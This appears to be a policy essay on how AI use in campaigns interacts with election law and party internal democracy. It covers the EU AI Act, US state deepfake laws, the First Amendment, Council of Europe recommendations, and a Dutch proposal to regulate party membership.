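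Neither law limits how much campaign work a party may give to AI. The AI Act exempts text from labelling if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility, so one employee could approve thousands of messages that volunteers might once have written. The Act also treats systems meant to influence how people vote as high-risk, but it leaves out tools that organise a campaign without dealing with voters directly. These rules are a reasonable way to protect voters from deception, but they give a leader no reason to keep volunteers.

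American states have also concentrated on deception. Between 2019 and 2025, 26 states passed laws that prohibit deceptive AI content in elections or require a label on it, and most apply only in the last 30 to 120 days before the vote. These laws leave campaigns free to use AI for fundraising emails or voter research. Enforcement is also difficult, because election boards often lack the technical skills to monitor campaigns.

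Gueorguieva and colleagues tested whether these laws were linked to how much AI content candidates used. They compared candidates in the same state before and after a law took effect, and adjusted for changes in other states over the same period. They found no clear difference overall. Federal candidates used slightly less AI content where a law applied, but state and local candidates did not. The researchers caution that the federal result doesn't show that the laws caused the change.

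The sample contains almost no AI labels. This isn't necessarily evidence of lawbreaking, because most of what candidates publish isn't deceptive and so doesn't need a label.

### Why American law leaves little room for party rules

An American state could not simply copy Germany's Parties Act. The First Amendment protects freedom of association, and the Supreme Court applies it to parties' internal affairs. In 1989 the court struck down California laws that dictated how parties organised their governing committees and limited how long their chairs could serve. A state can interfere in such matters only if that is necessary to keep elections fair and orderly, and making parties more democratic is not a sufficient reason.

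US states can require parties to choose their candidates in primaries, which the states regulate closely. Ordinary American voters therefore often have more say over candidates than European party members do. But primary voters don't belong to a body that meets between elections and can bargain with the leader.

A state could avoid part of the problem by attaching conditions to public money, which parties can turn down. It could match small contributions to parties that let contributors vote on their leadership, although a court might still object if the conditions went too far.

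### What the Council of Europe recommends

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, has made recommendations directly to parties. *Political parties and democracy* (2025), a resolution of its Parliamentary Assembly (PACE), calls on parties to strengthen local branches and their ties with unions and civil society groups, to choose leaders and candidates openly, and to give members places to deliberate. It also recommends online consultations and digital primaries, and asks parties to avoid manipulative microtargeting and disclose their digital advertising. The resolution is not binding and does not mention AI.

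Some of this advice is in tension with the report behind it. Schou warns that leadership primaries and membership ballots can concentrate power in the leadership, a risk familiar from the Five Star Movement's online votes. Schou sees more promise in the "middle layer" of branch officials, activists and affiliated organisations, and cites the SPD's regional organisations, which still have considerable influence over the party's leadership and direction. If AI takes over the work of that layer, a party could become easier for its leader to control even if it holds digital primaries every year.

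### The case against regulating parties

A government that can decide whether a party is democratic enough can use that power against its opponents. On 2 October 2025, the day it adopted its advice to parties, the Assembly also warned Georgia that banning opposition parties would create a "one-party dictatorship", according to Civil Georgia's *PACE Resolution Warns of Impending "One-Party Dictatorship"*. JAMnews' *The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe adopts a critical resolution* reports that a later resolution repeated the concern. In Turkey, the CHP lost its elected leadership through a lawsuit over whether a party congress had been fair, and internal democracy rules require courts to decide questions of this kind.

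The PVV is the only party in parliament that seems likely to break the proposed Dutch rules. Wilders calls the proposal a "PVV ban", though it would not ban anyone's opinions. In a parliamentary motion, his ally Bosma (2026) argued that membership parties undermine legislators' duty to vote without instructions, and asked the government to stop subsidising parties. Members can put pressure on a legislator, but so can a leader who personally chooses the next list of candidates.

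Formal democracy within parties has also often failed to restrain leaders, as in Fidesz under Orbán and the BJP under Modi. Sneller and Mohandis accept that parties with members have produced authoritarian leaders, and claim only that their rules would put obstacles in such leaders' way. The Dutch government points out that a small elite can dominate a membership party with the members' approval.

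If a regulator checks only whether a meeting took place, a government can't easily use it against opponents, but a sham party can easily comply on paper. Letting the regulator judge whether members had real influence would catch more sham parties, but it would also give a hostile government far more scope to act against its opponents. Sneller and Mohandis chose a short checklist and a fast appeal. A party that failed the pre-election check would have three days to go to court, and the judges would have to rule by noon on the fourth day after receiving the appeal.

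Giving members stronger rights to sue would keep the government further away from party affairs. Members could demand a secret ballot, a copy of the rules or a fair chance to contact one another, and a judge would decide. Such lawsuits work reasonably well in Germany, where the courts are independent, but the case against the CHP's leadership in Turkey also came from within the party.
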